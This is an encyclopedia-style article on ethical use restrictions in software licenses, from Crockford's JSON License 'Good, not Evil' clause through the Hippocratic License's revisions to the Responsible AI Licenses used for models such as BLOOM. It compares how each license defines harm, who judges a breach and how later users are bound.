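# Responsible AI Licenses and the earlier "do no harm" software licenses

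## The JSON License and its "Good, not Evil" clause

Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL, let people share AI models and code with the public while forbidding a list of harmful uses. Moral conditions in software licenses predate the current AI industry. In 2002 the programmer Douglas Crockford published the JSON License, which adds one sentence to a standard software license: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." In 2019 the programmer Coraline Ada Ehmke published the Hippocratic License, a longer attempt to forbid harm. Advocates of free and open-source software object to all three on similar grounds. Crockford's license is the simplest of them and has the longest record. For two decades, hosting sites, distributors and corporate lawyers had to decide how to handle its "Good, not Evil" clause.

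### What a license permits

A software license sets the terms on which a program's owner lets other people use, copy, change or share it. Copyright protects programs by default, and according to the Free Software Foundation's *Various Licenses and Comments about Them*, people in some countries may infringe it merely by compiling or running unlicensed code they have downloaded. A license removes that risk for people who follow its conditions.

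Permissive licenses, such as the MIT License and Apache 2.0, allow almost anything as long as copies keep the original notices. Copyleft licenses, the best known of which is the GNU General Public License (GPL), also require anyone who distributes a modified version to do so under the same terms. Both kinds of license let people use a program for any purpose.

Two organizations have written that principle down. The Free Software Foundation (FSF), founded in 1985, counts a program as free only if its users may run it, study and change it, redistribute copies, and distribute their modified versions. *What is Free Software?* numbers these freedoms from zero because the freedom to run a program was added to a list that had only three entries around 1990, and was placed first as more basic. Freedom 0 is the freedom to run the program "as you wish, for any purpose." According to the foundation,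 it applies to any kind of person or organization and any kind of job, and the user's purpose counts, not the developer's. Copyleft is compatible with these freedoms because it only stops people from taking them away from the next user.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), whose founders adopted the term "open source" in 1998, shared the aim but preferred to argue for it on practical grounds. It judges licenses against ten criteria derived from the guidelines of Debian, a volunteer-built operating system. Criterion 5 bars discrimination against persons or groups. Criterion 6 bars restrictions on using the program "in a specific field of endeavor," with business and genetic research as the examples. *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) explains criterion 6 mainly as a way to prevent license traps that would keep companies out. But the wording covers much more than commerce. When developers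 ask whether they can stop "evil people" from using their program, the OSI answers no: "Giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too."

Neither body can prevent a programmer from writing an unusual license. Their definitions have force because hosts and distributors use them as admission rules.

### The MIT License plus one sentence

JSON, short for JavaScript Object Notation, is a plain-text format that programs use to exchange data. Crockford, who insists that he discovered JSON rather than invented it, described it on a one-page website late in 2002 and posted some Java code there to show how a program could read it. In *The JSON Saga*, a July 2009 talk posted to YouTube two years later, Crockford (2011) recalled looking through the available licenses for the code and liking MIT's best. But the War on Terror had just begun, the president and vice president were going after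 "evil-doers," and he felt that he should do his part, so he added the "Good, not Evil" clause to the MIT license.

Crockford told the story for laughs. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, wrote in *Seven Notable Legal Developments In Open Source In 2016* (2017) that it was unclear whether Crockford meant the license as a joke, an oblique political statement or both. Crockford sounded more earnest in 2012. After a conference talk about the Syrian regime's use of open-source software to hunt down its opponents, he wrote on Google+ that the clause was "not effective at all" but at least stated his intention.

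SPDX's *JSON License*, an entry in its catalog of standard license names and wordings, gives the full text. Apart from Crockford's sentence, it follows the MIT License. Both licenses let anyone deal in the software "without restriction," subject to conditions. MIT's only condition is that every copy or substantial portion include the copyright and permission notices. Crockford's sentence comes right after that condition and before the usual warranty disclaimer.

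Because of the clause's position in the license, anyone who copies the code, or a substantial part of it, must reproduce the moral condition along with the notice. The license doesn't define good or evil, specify who decides between them, or set out a procedure for a breach. To enforce the clause, a copyright owner would have to sue for infringement and persuade a court that a particular use was evil.

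The license covers Crockford's code, not the JSON format, so anyone may write a JSON reader from scratch. But by the time of the talk, he was putting the clause on everything he wrote. Two of those programs became popular with web developers: JSLint, which checks JavaScript code for mistakes, and JSMin, which shrinks it so that pages load faster. Through these programs and the Java library, JSON-java, the clause ended up in many other people's projects.

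### IBM, Google Code, Debian and Apache

Crockford said in the talk that about once a year a different IBM lawyer wrote to him, asking to use his code in the company's software. The lawyer would explain that IBM was fairly sure it would not use the code for evil, but could not speak for its customers. Two weeks before the talk, Crockford had replied, giving "IBM, its customers, partners, and minions" permission to use JSLint for evil, and the lawyer had thanked him.

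Crockford is the only source for the anecdote, but a company can indeed examine its own conduct and still not know what its customers are doing. The OSI holds that users must be able to meet an open-source license's conditions without going back to the rights owner. IBM, however, had to go back to him, and it got a private exemption. According to Fontana, Crockford refused many requests from other developers to change the license itself.

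In December 2009, Google Code, a hosting site for open-source projects, banned Ryan Grove's PHP version of JSMin because of the "Good, not Evil" clause in its license, which Google considered non-free. Grove asked Chris DiBona, who ran Google's open-source work, whether every project containing JSMin would also be banned, and was told, "Sadly, yes." Google (2010) later explained that the site accepted only a small subset of OSI-approved licenses to oppose the proliferation of new ones.

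Within about a week, the rule affected Google's own projects. Grove (2009) reported in *Etherpad source includes JSMin, which Google Code doesn't allow* that the company had recently bought Etherpad, whose newly released source code included at least two versions of JSMin. DiBona asked Etherpad's maintainers to remove them, although nobody involved had accused anyone of using JSMin for evil. Grove found several more Google-sponsored projects with the same problem, and moved the PHP version to GitHub, a rival host that allowed it.

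Debian's developers took up the license again on March 26, 2010, when Thomas Koch told one of the project's mailing lists about an exchange with Crockford. Crockford had ended it by writing, "If you cannot tolerate the license, then do not use the software." Koch asked the list for a definitive yes or no. Josselin Mouette answered "Definitely non-free," adding that Crockford's clarification removed any doubt. Måns Rullgård (2010), in *Re: The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil*, agreed that it was best to treat the license as non-free, but suspected that Crockford would have a very hard time enforcing it in court. These were individual opinions rather than a formal ruling.

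The FSF does not accept Rullgård's doubt about enforceability as a reason to ignore the sentence. In its entry on the JSON License, it classes the sentence as a restriction on usage that conflicts with Freedom 0, and grants that the restriction might be unenforceable, "but we cannot presume that." If a court upholds the condition, a user who ignored it has been copying code without permission. In its entry on a University of Utah license, the FSF also notes that restrictions which probably fail under US copyright law might hold in some other countries. In the comments to *Apache and the JSON license* (2016), a reader of the Linux news site LWN thought a quick judgment against the license unlikely, because the nature of evil and a user's avoidance of it are matters of fact. If so, even a user who would eventually win might have to go through a trial.

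The Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after many widely used open-source projects, sorts outside licenses into three categories. Its projects may include software under Category A licenses, may include software under Category B licenses on certain conditions, and may not include software under Category X licenses. Fontana recounts that the foundation had long treated JSON-java as Category A. In October 2016, Ted Dunning complained on the foundation's legal mailing list that the license was "substantially hindering downstream adoption." On November 3, the foundation moved the license to Category X.

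Twenty days later, the Apache Software Foundation's vice president of legal affairs, Jim Jagielski (2016), announced in *JSON License and Apache Projects* that no project could start using code under the license. Projects that had already released software containing such code, without complaint from their communities, had until April 30, 2017 to replace or remove it, and had to tell their users about it in the meantime. Jagielski conceded that there had been no real outcry from users. The stated reason was that the OSI had not approved the license, so it was not open source. The foundation's *ASF 3rd Party License Policy* gives a fuller reason under the heading "Nonsensical licenses." Such licenses often contain subjective limits on use and name no arbiter, and the foundation does not want to surprise the people who build on its code.

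The ban affected software uses with no plausible connection to evil. Hadoop, Apache's system for processing very large data sets, needed the library only for testing. Its developers still classed this use as a blocker, the kind of fault that holds up a release, in *JSON.org license is now CatX*.

### The move to the public domain

JSON-java no longer carries the clause. In *update copyright*, its maintainer, stleary (2022), proposed on August 24, 2022 to put the whole library in the public domain at the author's request, and made the change three days later. Apache accepts versions from the September 2022 release onward as Category A. The project's front page, *JSON in Java*, now states that there are no conditions or restrictions.

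Some developers still objected that Japanese law, for one, does not define public domain, and asked for a named license such as MIT. In JSON-java's *License change request*, Crockford gave much the same answer he had given Koch twelve years earlier. He recommended that the developers not use the code if public domain was "not liberal enough" for them.

Older copies of JSON-java are still in use. In *JSON license*, Filipe Roque (2023) counted 473 plugins for Jenkins, a tool that automates software builds, that depended on JSON-java directly or indirectly. Of these, 104 used a free version, while 67 depended directly on a version from before the change. Grove's port of JSMin also outlasted the quarrel, but in *jsmin-php*, a project page frozen since 2017, Grove advises people not to use any version of JSMin because much better tools exist.

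### Undefined words and careful users

In the Debian discussion, Alexander (2010) remarked that because the license does not define good or evil, one could argue that everything is good for someone. Ben Finney, on the same list, was more worried about the chilling effect on honest users, who cannot tell whether their use infringes the terms.

Heather Meeker, a lawyer who advises companies on software licensing, played the problem down in *Good and not Evil* (2019). In her experience, the JSON License had seldom led to disputes, since nearly anyone who used the code could decide that their own purposes weren't evil. This is consistent with the refusals, because Google Code, Debian and Apache all pass code on to strangers, and IBM was asking about its customers. People who merely run JSLint can judge their own use, but a distributor cannot do that for everyone who receives the code.

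Some LWN readers thought the critics were taking relativism too far. One pointed out that hardly anyone thinks it evil to rescue a person who has fallen off a cliff. Another agreed that some acts are clear, but argued that users of a license must be able to classify nearly all their actions unambiguously and in advance, since a single mistake among hundreds of daily decisions would expose them to a charge of breach. The first reader then agreed that such a clause had no place in a software license.

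The cases where somebody might want the clause are also the ones where people disagree about what is evil. One LWN commenter gave the example of the US National Security Agency, whose employees would call their surveillance good, while many other people would call it evil. Crockford's sentence gives a court no basis for choosing between these views. People who know they are doing wrong are unlikely to read the license, so the code was, as another commenter put it, toxic only to "the good guys."

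One way to fix the clause is to list which acts count as evil. This is roughly what the Hippocratic License attempted and what RAIL does with its lists of forbidden uses. RAIL's founding paper treats the JSON clause as a warning. Such a list would have answered Finney's objection and perhaps that of IBM's lawyers. The FSF's verdict on the JSON License would have been the same even if Crockford had defined every word, because the FSF objects to the clause for restricting use.

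## The Hippocratic License and the Organization for Ethical Source

Coraline Ada Ehmke released the Hippocratic License on September 22, 2019. Like Crockford, she added a sentence to the MIT License. Crockford left his clause unchanged for two decades, but Ehmke and her collaborators rewrote theirs several times in two years, mostly in response to critics. With each major revision, they relied more on human rights law to define harm.

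### The Chef dispute

In September 2019 the tech writer Shanley Kane revealed that Chef, which makes software for managing computer infrastructure, had a contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Hunter (2020), in *Is Your Open-Source Code Fueling Human Rights Abuses?*, put the contract's value at $100,000. ICE was then under heavy criticism for separating children from their parents at the border. Seth Vargo, a former Chef employee, had written Chef Sugar, an open-source add-on to the company's main product, and he told Motherboard that he had trouble sleeping once he knew who was using it. After waiting 72 hours for Chef to respond, he deleted the code from GitHub and from RubyGems, the main distribution site for Ruby code. The Daily Dot quoted him as saying he had an obligation "to prevent my source from being used for evil."

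The deletion knocked some of Chef's customers offline for a while. Open-source licenses let people keep and republish their copies of the code, and Chef soon restored an earlier one. Its chief executive, Barry Crist, told employees that he too opposed family separation, but that he had decided to work with government institutions whether or not the company agreed with their policies.

In LeadDev's *From open source to ethical source* (2020), Ehmke says Vargo's predicament inspired her. She already had some standing among open-source developers as the author of the Contributor Covenant, a code of conduct for project contributors. In her launch text, preserved in Nexa's *An Ethical License for Open Source Projects*, she argued that technology is not politically neutral, since the GPS software that guides a diner to a restaurant also guides military drones.

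Before the Hippocratic License, other programmers had used licenses to restrict how people could use their software. Klint Finley's *An Open Source License That Requires Users to Do No Harm* (2019), published in Wired, mentions a 2006 program called GPU, whose license forbade military use, and the Anti-996 License of 2019, which requires users to respect labor standards. The day after the Hippocratic License was released, the British lawyer Andrew Katz criticized it in *Ethical Open Source Licence dilemma* (2019), listing Crockford's JSON License among well-meaning predecessors with vaguely drafted limits. Katz suggested leaving the software license alone and instead creating a certification mark that distributors could display only if they met an ethical standard.

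### Perens and the South African police

Version 1.0 banned uses that "actively and knowingly" harm or threaten the "physical, mental, economic, or general well-being of underprivileged individuals or groups." This is more specific than "evil"; for example, it doesn't cover accidental harm. But Ehmke did not define "harm," "well-being" or "underprivileged," or say who would decide what they meant.

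Bruce Perens, who wrote the Open Source Definition, answered the same month in *Sorry, Ms. Ehmke, The “Hippocratic License” Can’t Work*. He applauded the sentiment but thought the license hopeless. He argued that societies already have criminal law to stop people from doing wrong and civil law to compensate victims, and that one sentence in a copyright license cannot supplement both. He expected courts to find the terms unclear, and pointed out that many of the worst offenders are governments that copyright law doesn't reach. He said he would support Ehmke if she lobbied for better laws.

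Perens also thought the clause contradicted itself. His father had gone to Europe to fight the Nazis, and he argued that even a war of liberation harms people and leaves some of the losers underprivileged. He added that successful open-source programs cause economic harm by taking business from companies that sell rival products. He saw a problem with the license's name too, because the classical Hippocratic Oath forbids doctors to give a woman an abortive remedy, and he assumed that Ehmke, like him, was pro-choice.

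His best-known example is an older license, under which the University of California, Berkeley, released SPICE, a program for simulating electronic circuits. The license barred the South African police from using the program. By the time Perens came across it, apartheid was over and the police force had Black officers, who still could not use SPICE. He doubted that any South African police officer had ever needed a circuit simulator, but the clause did lead Debian to put the program in its "non-free" archive. In an earlier post, *When Licenses Discriminate*, which objected to a license aimed at ICE contractors, Perens recalled that getting the university to change the terms had been impossible. He had also written in a 1999 chapter for the publisher O'Reilly that people who had built on the restricted code had to keep the restriction in their own versions.

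The story rests on Perens's memory. When Debian developers tried to work out SPICE's terms in 1998, one of them posted extracts from Berkeley's license agreement in *Re: spice3 license and richard stallman*. The extracts include a rule against charging for the university's code but nothing about South Africa. The same developer said he had asked people at Berkeley for clarification and they ended up ignoring him, which is consistent with Perens's complaint that it was hard to get the terms changed. Perens's argument would hold even if he had a detail wrong, because a license records a judgment about a group at one moment, and that judgment stays in copies of the code after the group has changed.

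### From the UN Declaration to arbitration

Ehmke said she took the criticism seriously. The first fix appears in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Hippocratic License v1.1*, which drops the word "underprivileged" and bans harm to others "in violation of the United Nations Universal Declaration of Human Rights," which the General Assembly proclaimed in 1948. Ehmke told Finley that the declaration was 70 years old and well accepted as a definition of harm. In Boing Boing's *The Hippocratic License*, she argues that decades of rulings and scholarship have cleared up its ambiguities. Version 1.2 added a requirement that anyone using the software to run a service forbid their own customers to use that service for harm.

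Lawyers first helped draft the license for version 2.0, in February 2020. According to ScanCode LicenseDB's *Hippocratic License v2.0*, this version replaced the single sentence with two tests. Users could not break any applicable law that protects human, civil, labor, privacy, environmental or similar rights. If several countries' laws applied, the most protective one governed. The license also "advised" users to consult the Universal Declaration and the UN Global Compact, a set of principles for businesses. A copyright owner who heard of an alleged violation of those principles could give the user up to 90 days to investigate and respond. The owner could then end the license, and the user had another 90 days to stop using the code.

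*Skimming Hippocratic License Version 2.0*, by Kyle Mitchell, a lawyer who writes software licenses and is sympathetic to ethical ones, reviews this text clause by clause. Mitchell could not tell whether the UN principles were binding or only recommended reading, and thought they were written in the wrong form to be binding. Article 16 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for example, gives men and women the right to marry, which leaves unclear whether the license allows a government to use the software to reject same-sex couples' applications. Article 24 grants everyone rest and leisure, and it is hard to see how anyone could use a program to violate that. Mitchell advised drafters, "Don't incorporate your code of ethics by reference," and urged them to write their own rules and argue about them, however difficult that is.

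Sonar's *Evaluating an ethical license for corporate use*, which a company attorney wrote a week after the release, raised the separate objection that the copyright owner could end the license over any allegation, even one the owner had made up. This made the owner "judge, jury, and executioner." The attorney also worried that the penalty could be out of proportion to the offense. A minor breach of labor law normally leads to a modest fine, but under version 2.0 a company could lose the right to run software that its whole business depends on.

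Version 2.1 followed in March 2020 and dealt with several of these complaints. ScanCode LicenseDB's *Hippocratic License v2.1* states that users "shall" act consistently with the UN principles, which makes the principles now binding. Disputes about them go to an arbitrator under the Hague Rules on Business and Human Rights Arbitration, which a working group led by Bruno Simma, a former judge of the International Court of Justice, had launched three months earlier. The arbitration documents are public by default. A user may refuse to take part, but then loses the license at once. If a user persuades a court that the human rights terms are unenforceable, that user also loses permission to use the software, unless the court can repair the wording.

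Ehmke told Hunter that she did not want an American judge deciding whether a company like Amazon had violated human rights, and that corporations have every advantage in court. An arbitrator can decide whether a user has broken the license, and the lack of anyone to do this was the most obvious gap in "Good, not Evil". But the arbitrator would still have to apply the same general articles that puzzled Mitchell, and a careful user would learn whether a use was allowed only after a dispute had started.

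### Version 3.0

The Organization for Ethical Source, a nonprofit that Ehmke had since co-founded, turned to Corporate Accountability Lab, a legal nonprofit, for the next version. Sameeul Haque, a staff attorney there, wrote version 3.0, which came out in October 2021. In the lab's *Advancing Ethical Licensing and the Launch of Hippocratic License 3.0*, Haque rejects the claim that ethics are too subjective for a license, pointing out that bar associations discipline lawyers under written ethical rules and homeowners' associations regulate loud music at night. Haque concedes that version 2.1 relied on texts meant only for governments.

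Version 3.0 therefore has its own list, worded for companies and individuals. ScanCode LicenseDB's *Hippocratic License v3.0* (2021) gives the full text. Users may not hold anyone in forced labor, torture anyone, subject anyone to arbitrary arrest, or interfere with workers' right to organize. They must give equal pay for equal work. Most entries cite the treaty or declaration behind them, but only for context, and the license's own wording governs. This is close to what Mitchell had recommended. The right to rest and leisure, for instance, has become a duty to allow "reasonable limitation of working hours and periodic holidays with pay." People can still argue about the meaning of "reasonable," and of "arbitrary" and "degrading" elsewhere in the list, but courts regularly interpret these words.

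Version 3.0 made the rules more precise but also much broader. Earlier versions forbade harmful uses of the software, while version 3.0 governs the user's conduct even when it has nothing to do with the software. A company that used a licensed program only to draw maps on its website could lose its right to use the program for underpaying women in a warehouse. A violation further up the company's supply chain also counts as a breach.

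Developers can add any of sixteen optional modules to the Hippocratic License. Some define a wrong, such as ecocide, at length. Others exclude categories of users, including companies on a list of fossil fuel firms, targets of the boycott movement against Israel, and anyone who does business in the Xinjiang region of China. The law enforcement module excludes anyone who sells goods or services to a police agency, so it would have excluded Chef regardless of what ICE was doing with the software.

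That clarity creates the same problem as in SPICE. The Myanmar module bars people who trade with the military junta and any representative of the "Myanmar/Burmese government," with no end date. If a democratic government replaced the junta, its officials would still be unable to use the code. Modules that point to a list, such as the one based on US customs orders against forced labor, avoid this because the list can change, but whoever maintains the list decides who may use the program.

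Version 3.0 also tries to give victims a way to sue. In an ordinary negligence case, the injured person must prove that the defendant owed them a duty, broke it, and thereby caused them harm. Under version 3.0, the user accepts a duty of care toward people whom its supply chain directly affects, which is meant to establish the duty in advance. The idea came from the Lab's work on copyright licenses for ordinary goods, which began in 2017, according to *The CAL Copyright License*. In theory, a worker in a supplier's factory could sue a company that had accepted this duty by using a free program. It is unclear whether a court would enforce the duty, and Haque admits that only litigation can settle the question.

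The license no longer has an arbitration clause. A user who receives notice of a violation has 30 days to fix it or lose the license, and if a court finds a violation, the license ends immediately. If the user denies the violation, the copyright owner has to go to court, which Ehmke had said she wanted to avoid. The Organization for Ethical Source calls the license enforceable "to the extent we can say it." According to its FAQ, the Lab offers developers free legal advice but cannot litigate for them.

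### Friction for suppliers

Perens had objected that abusive governments would ignore a license. A draft FAQ for the license's website, *The Hippocratic License*, largely agrees, accepting that few legal remedies deter a state that is violating human rights. The drafters were aiming at the companies that supply such states. Their example is Palantir, a data-analysis firm that used open-source code in its work for ICE. A license can make that work slower and more expensive, much as layers of computer security hinder an attacker without guaranteeing safety. On vagueness, Ehmke replied that Perens was talking about gray areas, while she was concerned with the extremes.

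This is a better argument than the claim that the Universal Declaration means the same thing to everyone. A supplier like Palantir has lawyers, signs contracts and can be sued. But it can write a replacement or use an older version, so the friction depends on how hard the code is to do without.

The license also deters harmless companies. Kevin Fleming, who worked in the office of Bloomberg's chief technology officer, said that banks would never accept software whose terms made them promise not to violate human rights as the UN defines them, because they could not take the legal risk. Ehmke answered that she didn't want her software used by a bank that was scared to make that promise. Mitchell defends the same position in *Ethical Licenses Talking Points*, replying "That's the point" to the warning that a license will harm adoption.

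Fleming's banks were not planning any abuses, and neither was the attorney at Sonar, who sympathized with the license but still told colleagues to avoid it. The attorney expected most users never to notice the terms. Among those who did, a hostile company might exploit an ambiguity that would lead a scrupulous nonprofit to avoid the software.

### Adoption

That review concerned vcr, a Ruby library that records a program's web traffic so that developers can replay it in tests. It is the license's most prominent adopter. More than 15,000 code repositories depended on vcr when its maintainers switched from MIT to the Hippocratic License in early 2020. A year later, Debian's developers concluded that the new terms broke their guidelines. One of them reported in *Re: ruby-vcr: DFSG violation* that reverting to version 5.0.0, the last under MIT, took only a few patches, and that all six of the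 dependent packages tested still worked. A license change doesn't apply to copies that people already have, so anyone willing to maintain the old version can avoid the new conditions.

Smaller projects had adopted the Hippocratic License earlier. Third Bit's *First Do No Harm* (2019) announced that TidyBlocks had adopted it within six weeks of the license's release. By the end of 2020, the license's promoters counted hundreds of adopters, including the mapping library react-leaflet and the file-sharing company WeTransfer, which used it for all its open-source code.

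Growth seems to have stalled after that. The package index Libraries.io, in *Hippocratic License 2.1*, listed 195 packages under that version when vcr's newest release was from August 2024. It counted react-leaflet and its core library separately. *The Prevalence and Impact of Licenses in Open Software Projects* (2026) examined more than 131 million projects and found that 17% had a license. Of those, 65% used MIT, which is over 14 million projects. Packages and projects are different units, but the gap is too large for that to explain.

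Version 3.0 has attracted even less interest. Its code repository had 48 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, when Ecosyste.ms' *The Organization for Ethical Source* recorded it, while vcr and react-leaflet, both under version 2.1, each had more than 5,000. Popular libraries still use version 2.1, however. RubyGems' *vcr 6.3.0* (2024) lists both Hippocratic 2.1 and MIT for that release and shows over 150 million downloads of vcr across all versions, many presumably by people who have not read the terms.

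### The Organization for Ethical Source

Ehmke started the Ethical Source Movement on October 7, 2019, about two weeks after the license came out. The movement wants developers to be able to forbid harmful uses of the code they share, and it took inspiration from #NoTechForICE, a campaign by the Latinx and Chicanx group Mijente. Its working group grew to more than 150 people within a year and wrote a definition of ethical source with seven criteria. The software must benefit the commons, be created in the open, and have a welcoming and just community. Its developers must prioritize accessibility, put users' safety first, protect users' privacy, and encourage fair pay for contributors. Restrictions on use are thus one tool among several, and a project could largely meet these criteria under an ordinary license.

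The movement became a nonprofit under Swiss law in December 2020, with a grant from the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group. Ehmke, Don Goodman-Wilson and Tobie Langel led it at the start. In its founding announcement, Ehmke said that "software freedom must not come before human freedom."

The Organization for Ethical Source, now a US charity, also maintains the Contributor Covenant, which is far more widely adopted than the license. The covenant had more than 40,000 adopters by October 2019, and the organization says they now include nine of the ten largest open-source projects. The covenant governs how contributors treat one another and places no conditions on people who use the software, so a company's lawyers have little reason to object to it, which probably explains much of the difference in adoption.

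The Organization for Ethical Source released Contributor Covenant 3.0 on July 28, 2025. On March 4, 2026, it announced a $15,000 grant from the Open Research Community Accelerator for TMI-WEB, a research platform it is building with DePaul University as an alternative to expensive commercial software for qualitative data analysis. TMI-WEB has an ethical license, and the grant is meant to take it from a test version to its first full public release.

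## Responsible AI Licenses and how they differ from the earlier two

The first Responsible AI License is seven months older than the Hippocratic License, so Ehmke's license cannot have inspired it. Responsible AI (2019), the group now known as the RAIL Initiative, dated this source code license February 12, 2019. Ehmke began with a general ban on harm and spent two years making it more specific, while RAIL's drafters began with a list of particular things they did not want people to do with AI software.

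### The 2019 licenses

The RAIL Initiative worried that AI developers lose control of their software once they release it. Its example was a tool that helps doctors diagnose cancer but can also power a surveillance system. It offered two sample licenses, one for source code and one for the customers of a finished program. Both allowed every use except those on a list.

The source code license forbids certain uses in surveillance, computer-generated media, health care and crime. Many of these bans are easy to check. An insurer may not use the code to set premiums, nobody may use it to predict whether a person will commit a crime, and anyone who makes realistic fake video with it must add a caption, watermark or metadata label. Other bans are much broader than their headings. Under "Surveillance," users may not infer anyone's location "at any geographical level," which would rule out a program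 that guesses a visitor's country to pick a language.

If someone used the software in a forbidden way, the owner could disable it through built-in instructions, take possession of every copy without notice, and publicize the violation for a year. The user had no time to fix the problem, whereas version 3.0 of the Hippocratic License allows 30 days.

In an early *FAQ*, the RAIL Initiative conceded that "responsible" has no universal definition. It only wanted to give developers some leverage over how people used their work. It offered a separate license for each of the four areas so that developers could adopt just the restrictions they cared about. RAIL did not need the broad agreement that Ehmke had looked for in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

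### BLOOM and OpenRAIL

RAIL spread only after its drafters turned from code to model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Use restrictions work better on weights because weights are harder to replace. Anyone can write a JSON reader from scratch, and people who disliked vcr's new terms could go back to the old version. But *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) points out that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 reportedly cost more than $10 million to train. Few organizations can afford to make their own. The paper is RAIL's founding statement, and several of its authors belong to the initiative.

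The first big model under a RAIL license was BLOOM, a language model released in July 2022 that covers 46 languages. BigScience, the research collaboration that built it, wrote the license with the RAIL Initiative. BigScience (2022) had used Apache 2.0 for the resources used to develop the model, but put restrictions on the model itself.

The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* reports that people kept asking whether they were free to redistribute BLOOM. They were, but Meta had recently released models under comparable restrictions for research only, and the name "RAIL" covered both kinds of license. In August 2022 the initiative therefore proposed a naming scheme in *From RAIL to Open RAIL*. A letter after the name shows what the restrictions apply to: D for data, A for applications, M for models and S for source code. The prefix "Open" means the work is free of charge and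 recipients may relicense it on their own terms, as long as they keep the use restrictions. The general version of the BLOOM license, which BigScience (2022) dated August 18, is thus called OpenRAIL-M.

Under the same scheme, a license counts as a RAIL if it forbids certain uses and requires everyone who passes the work on, or builds something from it, to impose at least the same restrictions on the next user.

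OpenRAIL-M forbids thirteen uses. If a company takes a model released under this license and trains it further to run a customer-service chatbot, it may sell the result, keep its changes secret and write its own license. But that license must contain the thirteen restrictions, and the company must require its customers to comply with them. In a later *FAQ*, the RAIL Initiative compares this to copyleft. The comparison is only partly right, because the GPL requires modified versions to carry all of its terms, while OpenRAIL-M requires them to carry only the restrictions.

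The definitions extend this duty to cases that older software licenses did not have to cover. A new model counts as a derivative if its developer trained it on the first model's output so that it would perform similarly, which is known as distillation. Offering the model over the internet counts as distribution even if nobody receives a copy. The 2019 source code license had neither provision. It originally required distributors to include a copy of the license. Version 1.1, which Responsible AI (2022) dated November 20, added an explicit duty to bind later users, in nearly the same words as OpenRAIL-M.

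Licensors can also change the list. The company Stability AI and the research group CompVis adapted OpenRAIL-M for Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from text. They deleted the rules requiring users to disclose machine-generated content and forbidding them to impersonate people without consent, although both seem especially relevant to an image generator.

### The JSON clause as a warning

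Contractor and colleagues quote the JSON License when discussing what AI developers can learn from open source. They write that its "Good, not Evil" clause violates the Open Source Definition. Like Heather Meeker, they expect most users to convince themselves that they are not doing evil. Meeker saw little cause for concern, but Contractor and colleagues conclude that a clause is hard to enforce when nearly everyone believes they are obeying it.

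They propose instead drawing clauses from existing documents about responsible AI, such as the factsheets in which developers describe a model's training and weaknesses. A weather model trained on data from the northeastern United States performs very poorly elsewhere, so their sample clause forbids using it to forecast weather outside that region. The Hippocratic License has no comparable restriction. This one is based on the model's weaknesses, and users can follow it without settling any moral question.

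They also turn statements from the Montreal Declaration, a set of ethical principles for AI, into license terms, with less success. Their sample license forbids spreading "untrustworthy information, lies or propaganda." As with a ban on doing evil, people who break this term can easily deny it.

The founding paper does not mention the Hippocratic License. The RAIL Initiative's later FAQ lists its main inspirations as open source and Creative Commons, a family of standard licenses for creative works. RAIL's own histories and FAQs mention no contact with the ethical source movement. The closest link is an article in the FAQ's reading list, Christopher Moran's "Machine Learning, Ethics, and Open Source Licensing (Part II/II)," published in *The Gradient* in 2021, which discusses all three licenses. The documents therefore show that Crockford's license influenced RAIL, if only as an example to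 avoid, but they show only a resemblance to Ehmke's license.

Moran argues that many ethical licenses fall into a "Good, Not Evil" trap by being so broad that even well-meaning users cannot safely adopt them and owners cannot enforce them. Moran's example is the Do No Harm License, which excludes organizations that earn most of their income from activities supporting nuclear energy or warfare. If a library for detecting malware used that license, nuclear reactor operators could not use the library, even though the public has a strong interest in those operators' computers being secure. Moran preferred RAIL to broader licenses because it gives users a checklist rather than "a philosophical question."

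That description fits most of the 2019 source code license, the version of RAIL that existed when Moran wrote, but it fits OpenRAIL-M less well. Developers can easily tell whether they are using a model "to provide medical advice," which OpenRAIL-M's list forbids. But the list also forbids breaking any applicable law, and any use that has the effect of harming people based on their predicted personality characteristics. A developer may discover such harm only afterward. The Hippocratic License gained its own list in October 2021, and both licenses now mix clear rules with ones that need interpretation.

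### The three licenses compared

| | JSON License | Hippocratic License 3.0 | BigScience OpenRAIL-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the restrictions cover | Use of Crockford's code | The user's conduct in general | Use of the model, its derivatives and their output |
| Source of the standard | Two undefined words | A list that cites human rights treaties, plus optional modules | A list of thirteen uses that BigScience chose |
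| Who judges a breach | The license names nobody; a court, if the owner sues | The owner gives notice; a court decides disputes | The license names nobody; the licensor decides whether to act, and a court decides disputes |
| Remedy | A copyright suit | Loss of the license, after 30 days or at once if a court finds a violation; suits by people harmed | A lawsuit; the licensor may also restrict use remotely |
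| What binds later users | Copies must include the license text | Derivative works must use the same license | Any new license must repeat the use restrictions |

OpenRAIL-M has the most elaborate rules for binding later users but few provisions for what happens when one of them breaks those rules. It lacks the harsh termination clause of 2019 and leaves the licensor only the right to restrict forbidden uses, remotely or otherwise. The copyright grant is "irrevocable," though subject to the license's terms, and no clause ends it after a forbidden use. A licensor that hosts the model can cut off a customer's access but can't remotely stop a user who has downloaded the weights and runs them on a disconnected machine.

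Kyle Mitchell, who had reviewed version 2.0 of the Hippocratic License, found more gaps in the Open RAIL-M license in January 2023. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, he imagines that BigScience publishes a model, another company improves it, and somebody uses the improved version to harass a stranger online. The license requires the company to include the restrictions in its own terms "as an enforceable provision," but does not specify whether the company, BigScience or the victim can enforce them. The company must also "require" its users "to comply," which might mean putting a rule in a contract or threatening and suing violators. Mitchell could argue for either reading.

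Mitchell sketched a stronger license than OpenRAIL-M, which Mitchell thought "feels more acknowledgment than battle cry" by comparison. The stronger license would require developers to enforce the restrictions against their own users and report suspected violations to the original developer, and it would let victims sue. Version 3.0 of the Hippocratic License already tries to give victims that right.

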